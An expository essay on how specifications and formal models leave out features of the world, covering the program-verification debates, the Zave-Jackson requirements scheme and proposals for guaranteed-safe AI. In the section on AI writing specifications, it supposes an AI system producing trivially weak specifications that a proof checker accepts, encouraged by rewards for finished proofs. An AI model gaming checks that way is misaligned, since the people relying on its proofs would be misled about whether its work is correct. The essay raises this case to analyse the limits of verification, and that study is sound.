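# Specifications and reality: what manuals and formal models leave out, and how systems change the world to match them

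## Specifications, manuals and the world they describe

A specification is a statement, in ordinary or formal language, of what a system or a worker must achieve or do. Most organised work depends on documents that contain such statements, such as building contracts, software requirements and the steps a nurse follows before a blood transfusion. Every such document leaves out some features of the world, usually without harm. A transfusion checklist includes the patient's blood group but not the colour of the curtains. But sometimes an omitted feature turns out to matter, or the world no longer matches what the document says. People then have to decide whether to change the document, change the world or carry on regardless. Philosophers, software engineers and researchers who study work have all written about that decision, but they use different vocabularies, so a few terms need defining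 first.

### Manuals, procedures and specifications

A technical manual describes a device's parts, what happens when somebody presses a given button, and how hot the device can safely get. An operating procedure specifies what a person should do, usually in steps (close the valve, wait two minutes, read the gauge). A formal specification uses a language with exact rules, such as predicate logic, to state what must be true of a system, so that engineers can check a design against it by proof or calculation. Real documents mix these types. A car manual, for example, describes the engine and includes instructions to change the oil.

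The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* uses the example of a phone app that blocks calls from call centres. The customer wants annoying calls to stop. To achieve this, the specification requires the app to keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, check each incoming call against it, refuse the call if the number is listed, and otherwise let it through. This is already a full specification, although it is in plain English. Engineers might then rewrite it in a formal notation such as Z, which is based on set theory, to make it easier to verify that the finished program complies.

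Neither version deals with a call centre that rings from a new number. The specification presupposes a small imagined world that contains phone numbers, a list and incoming calls, and in that world an annoying call simply is a call from a number on the list. A simplified picture of this kind, in whose terms people write a specification, is a *model*. Manuals and procedures presuppose models too. The manual's model is typically a device in good order, with the parts it had when it left the factory. The procedure's model includes a worker with both hands free and a gauge that works. (The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith built his account of what correctness proofs can show on the dependence of programs on models.)

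*Practice* is what people actually do when they carry out a task, and it includes much that no document records. A technician who taps a gauge before reading it, knowing that it sticks, is following the procedure but also doing something its writers never thought of.

The words in a model need some tie to things that people can recognise. In *The meaning of requirements*, the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) calls such a tie a "designation", which pairs a formal term with an informal rule for telling when it applies. Good rules can be hard to find. In airline software, for example, it may be unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a "flight", or whether two planes can fly the same busy shuttle flight at once. Jackson advises starting with things that observers can reliably tell apart, such as planes, take-offs and landings, and using them to define more convenient words. A "trip",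 for instance, is a take-off together with the next landing of the same plane. Even a careful rule will have hard cases. It may be unclear whether "mother" includes stepmothers and adoptive mothers, or who counts as the "natural mother" in a surrogacy. The rule has to be good enough for its purpose during the working life of the system. A rule for "bird" that works in a children's zoo would be useless to someone studying evolution.

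Readers can rely almost completely on one kind of manual, the kind that describes a processor's instructions. When a programmer reads that an instruction copies the contents of one register (a small storage slot) into another, there is no real doubt about what the words mean or whether they are true. Jackson attributes this to the great care engineers took to build the computer so that the formal description would hold for practical purposes. The manual's accuracy therefore depends at least as much on manufacturing as on good writing. Nobody has engineered sales, payments or traffic accidents to fit a formal description in this way.

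### False descriptions and incomplete ones

A description is false if any part of it is untrue, as when a diagram shows a drain valve on the left and the valve is on the right. An incomplete description contains nothing untrue but leaves something out, such as how the valve behaves in a hard frost. The two faults need different remedies, though incompleteness is not necessarily a fault, since no description is complete.

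Philosophers of science draw a similar line between abstraction and idealisation. In an essay on abstraction, Sanchez Dorado defines abstracting as omitting what one deems irrelevant, and idealising as deliberately introducing falsehoods, as economists do when they assume that everybody is perfectly rational. Catherine Elgin defends both practices in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*. She argues that scientists ought to neglect the features a model skips, because too much information hides the patterns they want to understand. That seems right for understanding, but someone who acts on a description runs a further risk, because frost will freeze the valve even if it was irrelevant to the author's purpose.

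In use, an omission can also make a document false. A reader who finds five steps in a procedure normally assumes that five are enough. If the job needs a sixth, the implied claim that the list is complete is false, even if each of the five steps is correct. The phone app's blacklist works the same way. As a list of some call-centre numbers it is only incomplete, but the app treats every other number as welcome, which is often wrong. Whether an omission misleads readers therefore depends partly on what they are entitled to infer from it.

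### Direction of fit

When a description doesn't match the world, we can't tell from its wording alone which of the two should be changed. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. In the retelling in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, the two lists contain exactly the same items by the time both men reach the checkout, but the shopper's list is a guide to what he should buy, and the detective's is a record of what he does buy. Suppose both lists include butter, but the basket contains margarine. The shopper has picked up the wrong item, and changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list would not fix that mistake, whereas the detective should make exactly that change to his.

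Later philosophers, notably John Searle, called this contrast a difference in *direction of fit*, which is whether people should fix a mismatch by changing the description or by changing the world. The detective's list has a word-to-world direction of fit, as do assertions and predictions, while the shopper's list and commands have a world-to-word direction of fit.

In *Computational Intention*, the philosopher of computing Raymond Turner (2020) makes the same point using the greatest common divisor. A number z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if z divides both of them and no larger number does. By itself, this is only a definition. It becomes a specification when a programmer has to write a program that computes greatest common divisors. The test is that whenever the program returns z for the inputs x and y, z is their greatest common divisor. If the program fails, the programmer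 keeps the definition and changes the program. The definition becomes a theory of what the program does if somebody instead finds the program on a scrap of paper, runs it on a few inputs and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. The test is the same, but if the program fails it, the finder keeps the program and gives up the theory.

A description can also become a rule. Software projects often start with analysts who interview clients and develop a theory of what they want, revising it whenever they find that they have misunderstood. At some point they stop revising and give the document to the programmers, whose code must then conform to it. Turner describes this change with a phrase from Wittgenstein, saying that the proposition has been "hardened into a rule". The hardening is seldom complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computer science,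 Turner treats the idea that a specification always overrides the program as an idealisation. In real projects, people do revise specifications because the system would break a law of physics or cost too much, or because the document doesn't express what the client wanted.

Kim Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, argues that the pairing of two directions of fit suggests a symmetry that does not exist and that Anscombe never claimed. Anscombe contrasted mistakes in judgement with mistakes in performance. In one of her cases, a man in Oxford has shark tackle on his shopping list. No shop in Oxford sells it, so his basket cannot match the list, but he has not shopped badly. Frost adds that there is something petulant about telling the world that it ought to fit one's wishes, like complaining that last year's jeans ought still to fit. Such a demand makes sense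 only when it is addressed to someone who could do something about it.

Frost is criticizing a theory of beliefs and desires. Direction of fit still seems to work well enough for documents, where it only records which side people have agreed to change. But the shark tackle is still relevant, because if a manager insists that reality should match the plan, a particular person has to make it match and may not be able to.

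### A stock record and a shelf

In an invented example, a shop's stock record shows 12 items of a product, but the shelf holds 10. The staff can remove the mismatch in three ways.

They can correct the record to 10. The shelf stays as it was, and whoever consults the record next will have the right number, but the correction doesn't explain where two items went. In a very similar case, a warehouse of widgets, Jackson distinguishes expected stock from actual stock, which are easy to confuse. Expected stock is defined as all receipts minus all issues, while actual stock is what somebody finds by counting. Saying that the two are equal makes a further claim about the warehouse, which is true only if there is no theft, no "evaporation" and no widget that appears from nowhere. In the shop, the gap between 12 and 10 was evidence that a claim like this had failed or that somebody had made a bookkeeping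 mistake, and an assistant who overwrites the figure without a note destroys that evidence.

Correcting a stock record normally has no effect on the goods. The Alignment Forum's *The Map Is Not The Territory* similarly says that scribbling on a map does not change the territory, but half-jokingly makes an exception for a machine that reads a person's beliefs and acts on them. Shops have software somewhat like this. If it orders more stock whenever the recorded figure falls below 11, typing "10" triggers a delivery.

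They can put two more items on the shelf, which makes the record true by changing the world instead of the record. Whether this is right depends on what the 12 was for. If it was a target (the shop wants a dozen on display at all times), the record worked like the shopper's list, and restocking is what the shop should do. If the 12 was meant to report what was there, restocking covers up a loss. Either way, the shop may buy the two items or take them from another branch, whose own shelf is then two short.

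They can also change how they count. If the manager redefines "in stock" to include the two items on order, the total becomes 12 and the check passes. But the shelf still holds 10 items, nobody knows any more about it than before, and a customer who wants 11 can still only get 10.

Changing a counting rule is sometimes justified. If two returned items were sitting unopened in the back room, a rule that covered only the shelf was a poor one, for the same reason that "flight" is a poor starting point for an airline. The new rule is then justified by a reason unrelated to the mismatch. One test is whether the manager would have wanted the rule even if the figures had agreed. Even when the new rule is good, people who still read the number in the old way will misunderstand it.

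A check can also pass for the wrong reason even when nobody has chosen to redefine anything. The control panel at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant had an indicator meant to show whether a certain valve was shut, but it actually showed whether the current was on or off in the electromagnet that worked the valve. During the 1979 accident, the panel indicated "shut" while the valve was open, and Jackson lists this among the contributory causes. He thinks the mistake was easy to make because nobody had explicitly written down what "valve shut" meant.

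### Good enough for what, and at whose expense

The example raises two questions that recur wherever people or machines work from descriptions. The first is when a description is good enough to act on. That depends on the particular action, not only on whether the description is true. The false record of 12 items does no harm to a customer who wants three, but it misleads one who wants 11. The corrected record of 10 is true, but it is no use to a buyer who needs to know whether the plugs fit British sockets. People often have to judge whether a description is good enough before they know which omissions will matter.

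The other question is who bears the burden when people alter the world to match a description. The burden is often small and worthwhile. In *Reference*, David Chapman points out that keeping names and things together takes practical work, some of which involves altering the things. For example, an owner hangs a metal tag on a dog's collar, or has a vet inject a microchip with the dog's registry number, so that strangers can return the dog. Governments do the same to whole populations for the sake of what the political scientist James C. Scott called legibility, and the burden there can be much larger. Chapman also observes that the routine work of keeping a model and the world matched can make up for the model's defects so well that they look like ordinary hassle, and nobody notices that the model is wrong.

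Suppose head office in the invented shop is tired of wrong stock figures and orders the staff to scan every item each time it leaves the shelf, even if a customer only wants to look at it. The record will probably become more accurate, which helps head office, but the extra scanning takes up the time of the assistants and the people waiting in the queue.

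## What a proof of correctness proves

Somebody has to count the items on the shelf to check a stock record, but a program and its specification are both texts. If both are written in languages with exact rules, a programmer can try to prove that whatever the program does will satisfy the specification. Computer scientists call this *program verification*. A proof covers every input, while a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, so verification is attractive for software that controls aircraft or weapons. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about how much confidence such a proof should give the people who depend on the software.

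### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were on their way to the United States. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe it. The system was new, relations with the Soviet Union were not especially tense, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. In fact the moon had risen and was reflecting radar signals back to earth, which the system's designers had not foreseen.

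Nobody had proved the warning system correct, but Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof would not have prevented the alarm. He pictures the program on the left, the world on the right, and the model between them, like a pair of glasses through which the program "looks at" the world. For example, designers of a system that gives patients drugs might assume that the body absorbs a drug in proportion to the patient's weight. The program then works with weights and doses, and has no access to anything about the patient that the designers left out.

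Smith accepts that models must leave things out, since nobody could think or compute otherwise. Problems arise because computers act in the whole world, including the parts their models omit. Many traffic lights rely on metal detectors under the road, and their designers assumed that a vehicle contains enough metal to set one off. Bicycles often contain too little iron, so the lights may not change for a cyclist. Smith also once saw the other road's light turn green while a tractor was still halfway across a junction, because the tractor was slower than any vehicle in the model.

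Model theory is logicians' exact theory of how statements in a formal language relate to a model, including which of them are true in it. Smith says all work on program verification descends from this theory, which covers only the left half of his picture. He thought nobody had a theory of the right half, the relation between the model and the world.

A correctness proof relates two texts written in terms of the same model, and doesn't check that model against the world. The specification describes the result the programmers want (one milk delivery at each shop, by the shortest route), and the program gives the steps (drive four blocks north, turn right, stop at the grocer's). The proof shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. Smith proposed calling this *relative consistency*, because it establishes only that two formal descriptions agree. He thought it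 "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to call it correctness.

### Factors of 14, and a refrigerator

Two descriptions can agree and both be wrong. In Smith's example, a programmer wants to split a number into two smaller factors and writes this specification:

Given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C.

The programmer then writes a program, proves that it meets the specification, and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. It returns 1 and C for any input C, which meets the specification because 1 × C = C. The proof is correct, but the programmer forgot to specify that the factors must be other than 1 and C.

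Smith's second version adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, but a program can satisfy it by returning −1 and −14. We can extend the example by requiring both numbers to be greater than 1, which rules out the negative answers but still allows 4 and 3.5. Restricting A and B to whole numbers rules those out too, but then 13 has no correct answer because it is prime, and the programmer has to decide what the program should do with primes. Each correction depends on someone noticing that an answer isn't what they wanted.

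Smith still thought proofs were worth attempting. To construct one, programmers have to make their model explicit, and they often discover this sort of bug while trying.

His other example is a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer wants to be happy with anything that meets it. A first version might require an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a power consumption of no more than 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. A very cold plastic bag could meet all of these requirements, and so could a machine that weighs more than a ton or one that throws projectiles at whoever opens the door. Human suppliers don't deliver such things because they read contracts with common sense, but Smith saw no prospect of writing all of it into the contract.

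The same contract is also too strict. A customer could unplug the refrigerator, put a running toaster inside it or take it into outer space, and then complain that the temperature was no longer between 3 and 6 degrees. We would blame the customer, but the specification doesn't cover proper use. To rule out these complaints, its author would have to describe part of the kitchen as well as the refrigerator.

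### What has to be true of the world

University of Waterloo's *Terminology* gives definitions from *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), a paper by the software engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. A *requirement* expresses what the customer wants to be true in the world. A *domain assumption* describes how the world is, with or without the machine. They use *specification* more narrowly, for what the machine should do. Jackson adds that a specification should contain enough for engineers to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings.

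With K for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, Zave and Jackson's condition for success is

K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows logically from the statements on its left. So engineers who want R have to find a specification S that is sufficient for R, given K.

A simplified version of the Thule system might look like this:

- R: the station signals an attack only if missiles are approaching.
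- S: the computer signals an attack only if the radar receives echoes of a certain pattern.
- K: only approaching missiles produce echoes of that pattern.

Suppose the computer signals an attack. By S, the radar has received echoes of the pattern, and by K, missiles are approaching. So R follows from K and S. Suppose also that somebody has proved that the program satisfies S. Then the moon rises, the radar receives echoes of the pattern and the computer signals an attack. S is still true, since the computer did exactly what S allows. But K is false, and on this occasion R is false too. Both proofs survive, because all they ever established was that R holds if K does and the machine obeys its program. A programmer who went through them line by line after the false alarm would find nothing to correct. (At Three Mile Island, the false K was that the valve always closed when the current to its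 electromagnet was off.)

K has a different direction of fit from R and S. If R or S turns out to be untrue, the engineers should change the machine, but if K is untrue, they should normally change K. In this case they would have to revise it to include the moon as a source of such echoes. R then no longer follows from the old S, so they need a new S, which might require the computer to ignore echoes from that far away. Sometimes people can instead change the world to make a false K true. That isn't practical with the moon, but a city could, for example, keep bicycles away from its metal-detecting traffic lights.

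Zave says that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". Someone still has to find out whether K is true. Smith says people mostly do this by using a system for a long time where it has to work, while leaving room for it to fail. He doesn't think simulation can replace this, because programmers build the simulated world from a model too. If nobody thought of the moon when they wrote the specification, the simulator probably won't include it either. This worried him about the missile defence system the United States was then planning, which would need at least ten million lines of code and could be tested realistically only in a nuclear war.

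### Objections from computer science and philosophy

Smith assumed that a proof can at least establish that a program agrees with its specification, but De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had doubted even that in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They pointed out that mathematicians often publish mistaken proofs. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. Mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem gradually, as they read the proof, restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought nobody would do this for the proof of a program, because it is long and dull and doesn't apply to any other program. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED".

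De Millo and colleagues considered such verifiers "out of the question", but programmers now have software that checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to read the 20,000 lines. Somebody still has to read the specification and decide whether it expresses what people want. That is easier, because a specification is often much shorter than the program, and the social process that De Millo and colleagues describe seems well suited to it.

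Their other objections are harder to answer. Requirements begin as ordinary talk and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other cannot itself be formal. They also argue that comparing a program with a specification is valuable only if the two started out independent. In practice, when a program fails, programmers revise it in light of the specification, or revise the specification in light of what they learned from the failure. The two then agree partly because people have adjusted them to each other.

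Real specifications are also complicated and change often. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates, and a production system's specification might change daily or hourly. A proof about one version may not hold for another that differs by a single line.

Some practitioners welcomed the paper. In *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a developer with ten years' experience of statistical software could not recall a case where a correctness proof would have been useful. According to Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, the paper led to less funding for verification, and students were told to stay out of the field. People still argue about it. Lipton (2019), in *a polemical overreach*, reports that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose it for a collection of classic papers, a colleague told him to leave it out.

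The philosopher James Fetzer objected for a different reason. The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had devised a logic for reasoning about programs, hoped for a confidence in programs "limited only by the reliability of the electronics", as Communications of the ACM quotes him. In *Program verification*, Fetzer (1988) replies that "program" can mean either an algorithm or something that runs on a machine. An algorithm is an abstract structure that people can prove things about, but a running program is part of a physical process, and we can only learn how such a process behaves from experience. He concludes that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

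### Replies from the verifiers

Ten researchers sent an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), to the journal that had published Fetzer's article. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused him of attacking a straw man, saying that nobody in the field claimed a proof could guarantee what the hardware would do. They also said his argument would count equally against most of theoretical computer science. Fetzer answered that Hoare had made such claims, and that he didn't think verification was useless, only that nobody should pursue it in the belief that it could guarantee performance. By this point the two sides disagreed more about what verifiers had promised than about what proofs can do.

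One of the ten, Nancy Leveson, later took a position close to Smith's. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), by the logician Jon Barwise, discusses several of the calmer replies. Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) conceded that a physical logic gate doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but they thought the gap too small to matter. If it did matter, they said, physics would be impossible too. Dobson and Randell treated a correctness proof as evidence that a program will work, and as grounds for ruling out certain kinds of error.

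Barwise thinks that verification is applied mathematics and has its usual limits. A theorem about a bridge is a theorem about a model of the bridge, and engineers rely on it because they have good reason to think the model fits. He says verifiers are in a strong position by that standard, because people built computers and understand them well. He is much less optimistic about proving that a whole system will do its job in the world. That would require a good model of the system's surroundings and users, including the users' beliefs, wishes and ability to use a mouse, and he says such a model would be much harder to build than one of a computer or the solar system.

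Barwise's article quoted Hoare as saying that people can, in principle, deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. A reader, the mathematician Richard Dudley, pointed out that Hoare's sentence included the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words didn't settle the matter, because "environment" could mean either the actual surroundings or a mathematical description of them. If it means the description, Hoare's claim is plausible, but somebody still has to find out whether the description is true.

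### Does every specification depend on a model?

Ladkin (1996) answers Smith in *Limiting Program Verification*. He grants that a proof doesn't guarantee that a program will do what people intended, and says that almost everybody in software engineering already accepts this, but he denies that it's true of every program.

Ladkin's main argument is that Smith confuses modelling something with describing it. A scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel is a separate object that resembles the real aircraft in some ways and differs from it in others, so we can ask how good the resemblance is. But someone who says that there are five oranges in a bowl is describing one feature of the bowl and leaving out the rest, not building a second bowl. Ladkin sees no reason to believe Smith's claim that all abstraction does some "violence" to its subject, since "My jacket is red" is just as true if the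 speaker doesn't mention the pockets.

He also borrows an argument from the philosopher George Berkeley. If we could know the world only through models, we could not tell whether a model resembled it. We evidently can tell in some cases, so we must have some access to the world without the model, and we could then describe the world directly in the specification.

Ladkin's jacket example is safe because nobody relies on the sentence to be complete. The Thule system did rely on completeness, as did the phone app with its blacklist. The Thule system depended on the claim that *only* missiles produce such echoes, which is false if anything else produces them, even something its author didn't consider, such as the moon.

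Ladkin's best cases come from mathematics. A program that computes greatest common divisors has a mathematical requirement, so errors can't come from a mismatch between model and world. Programmers can prove such a program correct down to the hardware. Ladkin suggests covering the hardware by weakening the specification to "either the hardware has failed or the answer is right". If the answer is then wrong, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer. He treats human operators similarly, with specifications such as "if the crew do what the manual tells them, the aircraft will do such-and-such". These devices are useful, but they move "the hardware is sound" and "the crew follow the manual" into K, and Ladkin agrees that it may be harder to make sure the crew do follow it. He says there is no such device for mistaken requirements.

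Smith's factoring example is also pure mathematics, but it still went wrong. The difference seems to be that mathematicians settled long ago what "greatest common divisor" means, whereas Smith's programmer made up a definition on the spot. So some programs can be correct in the full sense that Smith denied. This requires that people already agree exactly on what they want and that the program's job doesn't depend on uncertain facts about its surroundings, neither of which is true of a missile-warning system.

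### Bugs around verified software

In 1985, Smith gave a few hundred lines as the limit for verified programs, but by 2017 researchers had verified much larger ones. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three of these, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which ranged from 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers. Programmers often make mistakes in this task because messages can arrive late or in the wrong order and any of the computers can crash. All three programs had machine-checked proofs. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

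| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that a server would carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| The verified protocols | 0 | |

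Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the surroundings. Chapar's designers, for example, promised that nobody would see an effect without its cause. Suppose that one user stores the value "NA" and then replaces it with "Request", and a second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply". A third user who can see "Reply" should also be able to see "Request". The algorithm guaranteed this on the assumption of a reliable network, which is part of what Zave and Jackson call K. That assumption was false, because the servers communicated through a protocol that can deliver the same message twice. If the message containing "NA" arrived a second time, the third user's server stored it again over "Request", and the user saw "Reply" without "Request".

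Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is at least as important as the 16 bugs they did find. Protocols are the most intricate part of these systems, and the researchers looked specifically for mistakes in them during a project that lasted more than eight months. They found many such mistakes among the known bugs in mature, unverified distributed systems. All 16 bugs were where verified code meets something else, typically in a few hundred lines, so testers have a good idea of where to look. The researchers built a testing kit for those places that detects 13 of the 16. Three research prototypes are a small sample, though, and the researchers warn that they may have missed bugs in parts they examined less closely.

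Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, provide a larger body of evidence. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the others', it was probably wrong. This works only if every program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith avoids 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined and 52 for which it allows more than one result. Over three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of GCC mistranslated a comparison between 1 and 255.

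Yang and colleagues also used Csmith to test CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. They found that it too had silently produced incorrect code, but the bugs were in parts that the proof didn't cover. The middle part of CompCert, which the proof did cover, had none of the bugs they found in the middle of every other compiler. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, even after about six years of processor time. The passage reporting this appears in Lipton (2019), *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, a blog post by one of the three people who declared in 1979 that verification was bound to fail.

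A later result makes CompCert's advantage look smaller. John Regehr, a member of the Csmith team, ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, and found no bugs. But GCC made only one mistake in the first million, and neither GCC nor Clang, another ordinary compiler, made any in the second. Bug reports and fixes had made ordinary compilers nearly as reliable as the verified one, at least on the kind of programs Csmith generates. CompCert's proof still covers other kinds of programs, for which GCC's users depend on somebody having tested something similar.

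### When AI writes the specification

People increasingly use AI to write code they don't fully understand, which gives them a new reason to want proofs. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026), a short web article, lists this and better tools among the causes of a revival of interest in verification. It also says that Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, is attracting new learners. This is evidence of demand for proofs, but it doesn't show how often the specifications express what their users meant.

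Suppose, as in Smith's example, that somebody asks an AI system in English for a program that factors numbers, together with a specification and a proof. The system could specify that A × B = C, write a program that returns 1 and C, and prove that the program meets the specification. Lean would accept the proof. The system could also restrict the specification to inputs that never occur, so that any program would satisfy it. It is easy to prove that a program meets a weak specification like these, so a developer who trains a system by rewarding finished proofs might encourage such specifications.

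The old objection about independence also applies with more force. If the same system writes both texts from the same request, one misunderstanding can end up in both, and the proof will go through. Having people write the program by hand doesn't remove the problem of assumptions. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* describes bugs in several implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, even though Raft has a formal specification. It concludes that code is only as solid as its implementers' assumptions, whether the implementers are humans or language models. (Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion.)

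A proof checker cannot count the specifications that fail to express what people meant, because it has no access to what they meant. To count them, somebody has to record the intention separately, for instance as a list of inputs with good and bad answers. A factoring specification is too weak if it accepts 1 and 14 as an answer for 14, and too strong if it rejects 2 and 7. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, course notes on the 2017 study by Fonseca and colleagues, warns that a specification "may promise too little or too much". Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing specifications as well as programs. The two specification bugs they found are too few to estimate how often such faults occur, and in any case they came from systems that human experts had specified.

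Any such count would also depend heavily on the subject. An AI system specifying greatest common divisors can copy a definition that mathematicians agree on, but it has no such definition to copy when specifying a refrigerator. Even a good list of examples catches only the mistakes its authors thought of, so a list for the Thule system would have helped only if its designers had thought to include the moon.

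## Formal guarantees for AI systems that act in the world

In Zave and Jackson's scheme, a proof about a machine helps the customer only if the domain assumptions, K, are true. Engineers often leave K unwritten, but they could write it down as mathematics and prove something about the machine and its surroundings together. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this for AI systems, especially ones that act with little supervision or whose mistakes would be very harmful. A "guaranteed safe" system would come with a proof that, in a stated model of the world, it is very unlikely to cause certain kinds of harm.

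### Why a proof might be worth having

Developers mostly judge AI systems by testing them. The gaps that tests leave matter more for a neural network than for ordinary software, because its behaviour depends on a huge number of values set during training, and nobody can read them as a programmer reads code. Testers also make the domain assumption that the situations they tried resemble the ones the system will meet. If they wrote that assumption down, other people could at least check it.

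A world model has to be true, but it can claim very little. An engineer can't predict when people will put their kettles on, but she may know that a town's demand never jumps by more than 20 megawatts in a second. A proof that relies only on this limit holds for anything the town does within it. Ladkin's example of the oranges applies here, because the limit describes one feature of the town and isn't a miniature copy of it.

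Computer scientists call such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the world can do and usually more. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds mathematicians to develop languages for writing these models, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Over-approximation seems the best answer to Smith's worry about the gap between model and world, because people can't describe everything but may be able to write a model loose enough to allow whatever happens.

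### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, using the quantities in the world model. The *verifier* is software that tries to prove that the AI system satisfies the specification in the world model. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is K, the safety specification is R, and the AI system takes the place of S.

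If the verifier succeeds, it produces a *proof certificate*, which other people can check for themselves. If it fails, it may produce a counterexample, a situation in the model where the system breaks the specification. Developers can then use it to retrain the system and try again.

A certificate applies to only one version of a system, so retraining the network means verifying it again. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann points out that someone who receives a certificate also needs good reason to believe that it belongs to the system they are about to install.

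Dalrymple and colleagues allow stronger and weaker versions of each part, and the guarantee is only as strong as the weakest part. A world model, for example, could be a learned simulator that nobody can inspect or an explicit model that experts have audited.

### A battery on an island

In an invented example, an island's power grid should run at 50 hertz. The frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use, and falls when they supply less. The operator wants a neural network to control a large battery that can deliver or absorb power quickly.

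Let x be the difference between the actual frequency and 50 hertz. Let u be the power the battery delivers, in megawatts (negative when it absorbs power), and let d be the surplus or shortfall in the rest of the grid. The world model is that, one second later,

x_next = x + 0.01(u + d), where d can be anything from −20 to 20.

This line already contains four domain assumptions:

- K1: the frequency is the same everywhere on the island.
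- K2: each megawatt of surplus raises the frequency by 0.01 hertz per second, whichever generators are running.
- K3: the rest of the grid is never more than 20 megawatts out of balance.
- K4: the battery delivers whatever the network asks for.

The safety specification is that x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Choosing this range means also assuming that no frequency within it harms customers or their equipment (K5).

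The verifier only has to prove that if the frequency is within the limits now, it will still be within them a second later. If the frequency is also within the limits when the network takes over (K6), it will stay there, so the verifier doesn't have to follow the grid through every possible future.

Near the upper limit, the worst case is a surplus of 20 megawatts. The specification then requires x + 0.01(u + 20) to be at most 0.5, so u can be at most 30 − 100x. By the same reasoning at the lower limit, u must be at least −30 − 100x. At exactly 50 hertz, the network may therefore absorb or deliver up to 30 megawatts, but at 50.5 hertz it must absorb at least 20. The verifier now only has to check that the network's output stays between these two bounds for every x from −0.5 to 0.5, which software can do by calculation from the network alone.

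The network gets x from a meter, which we have so far assumed to be perfect (K7). If the meter can be wrong by up to 0.02 hertz, the engineers can allow for that by narrowing the permitted range by 2 megawatts at each end. They don't need to know the error at any given moment.

The proof is valid, but the model leaves out how much energy the battery holds. If the rest of the island is 20 megawatts short for long enough, the battery will run out and the frequency will collapse. The calculation could not have revealed that K4 was false.

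The engineers can add the battery's charge to the model, but then the verifier will reject every controller, since no battery can cover a permanent shortfall. They need a further assumption, for example that the generators always make up a shortfall within 15 minutes. A reserve of 5 megawatt-hours would then be enough, but someone still has to check whether the generators are that quick.

### What a probabilistic guarantee would state

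K3 is unlikely to always hold, because a large generator can break down. A realistic guarantee would therefore include a probability, for example "in this world model, the chance that the frequency leaves the limits in any given hour is at most one in a million".

If the chance of failure in any hour is at most ε, whatever has happened before, the chance of getting through n hours without a failure is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this is about 99.1% for a year of 8,760 hours. For a thousand such islands, the guaranteed chance that all of them get through the year falls to about 0.02%. The limit on ε is also hard to meet because it must hold whatever has happened before. A storm that disables one generator makes another more likely to fail, but the chance of failure must still be no more than one in a million in the middle of the storm.

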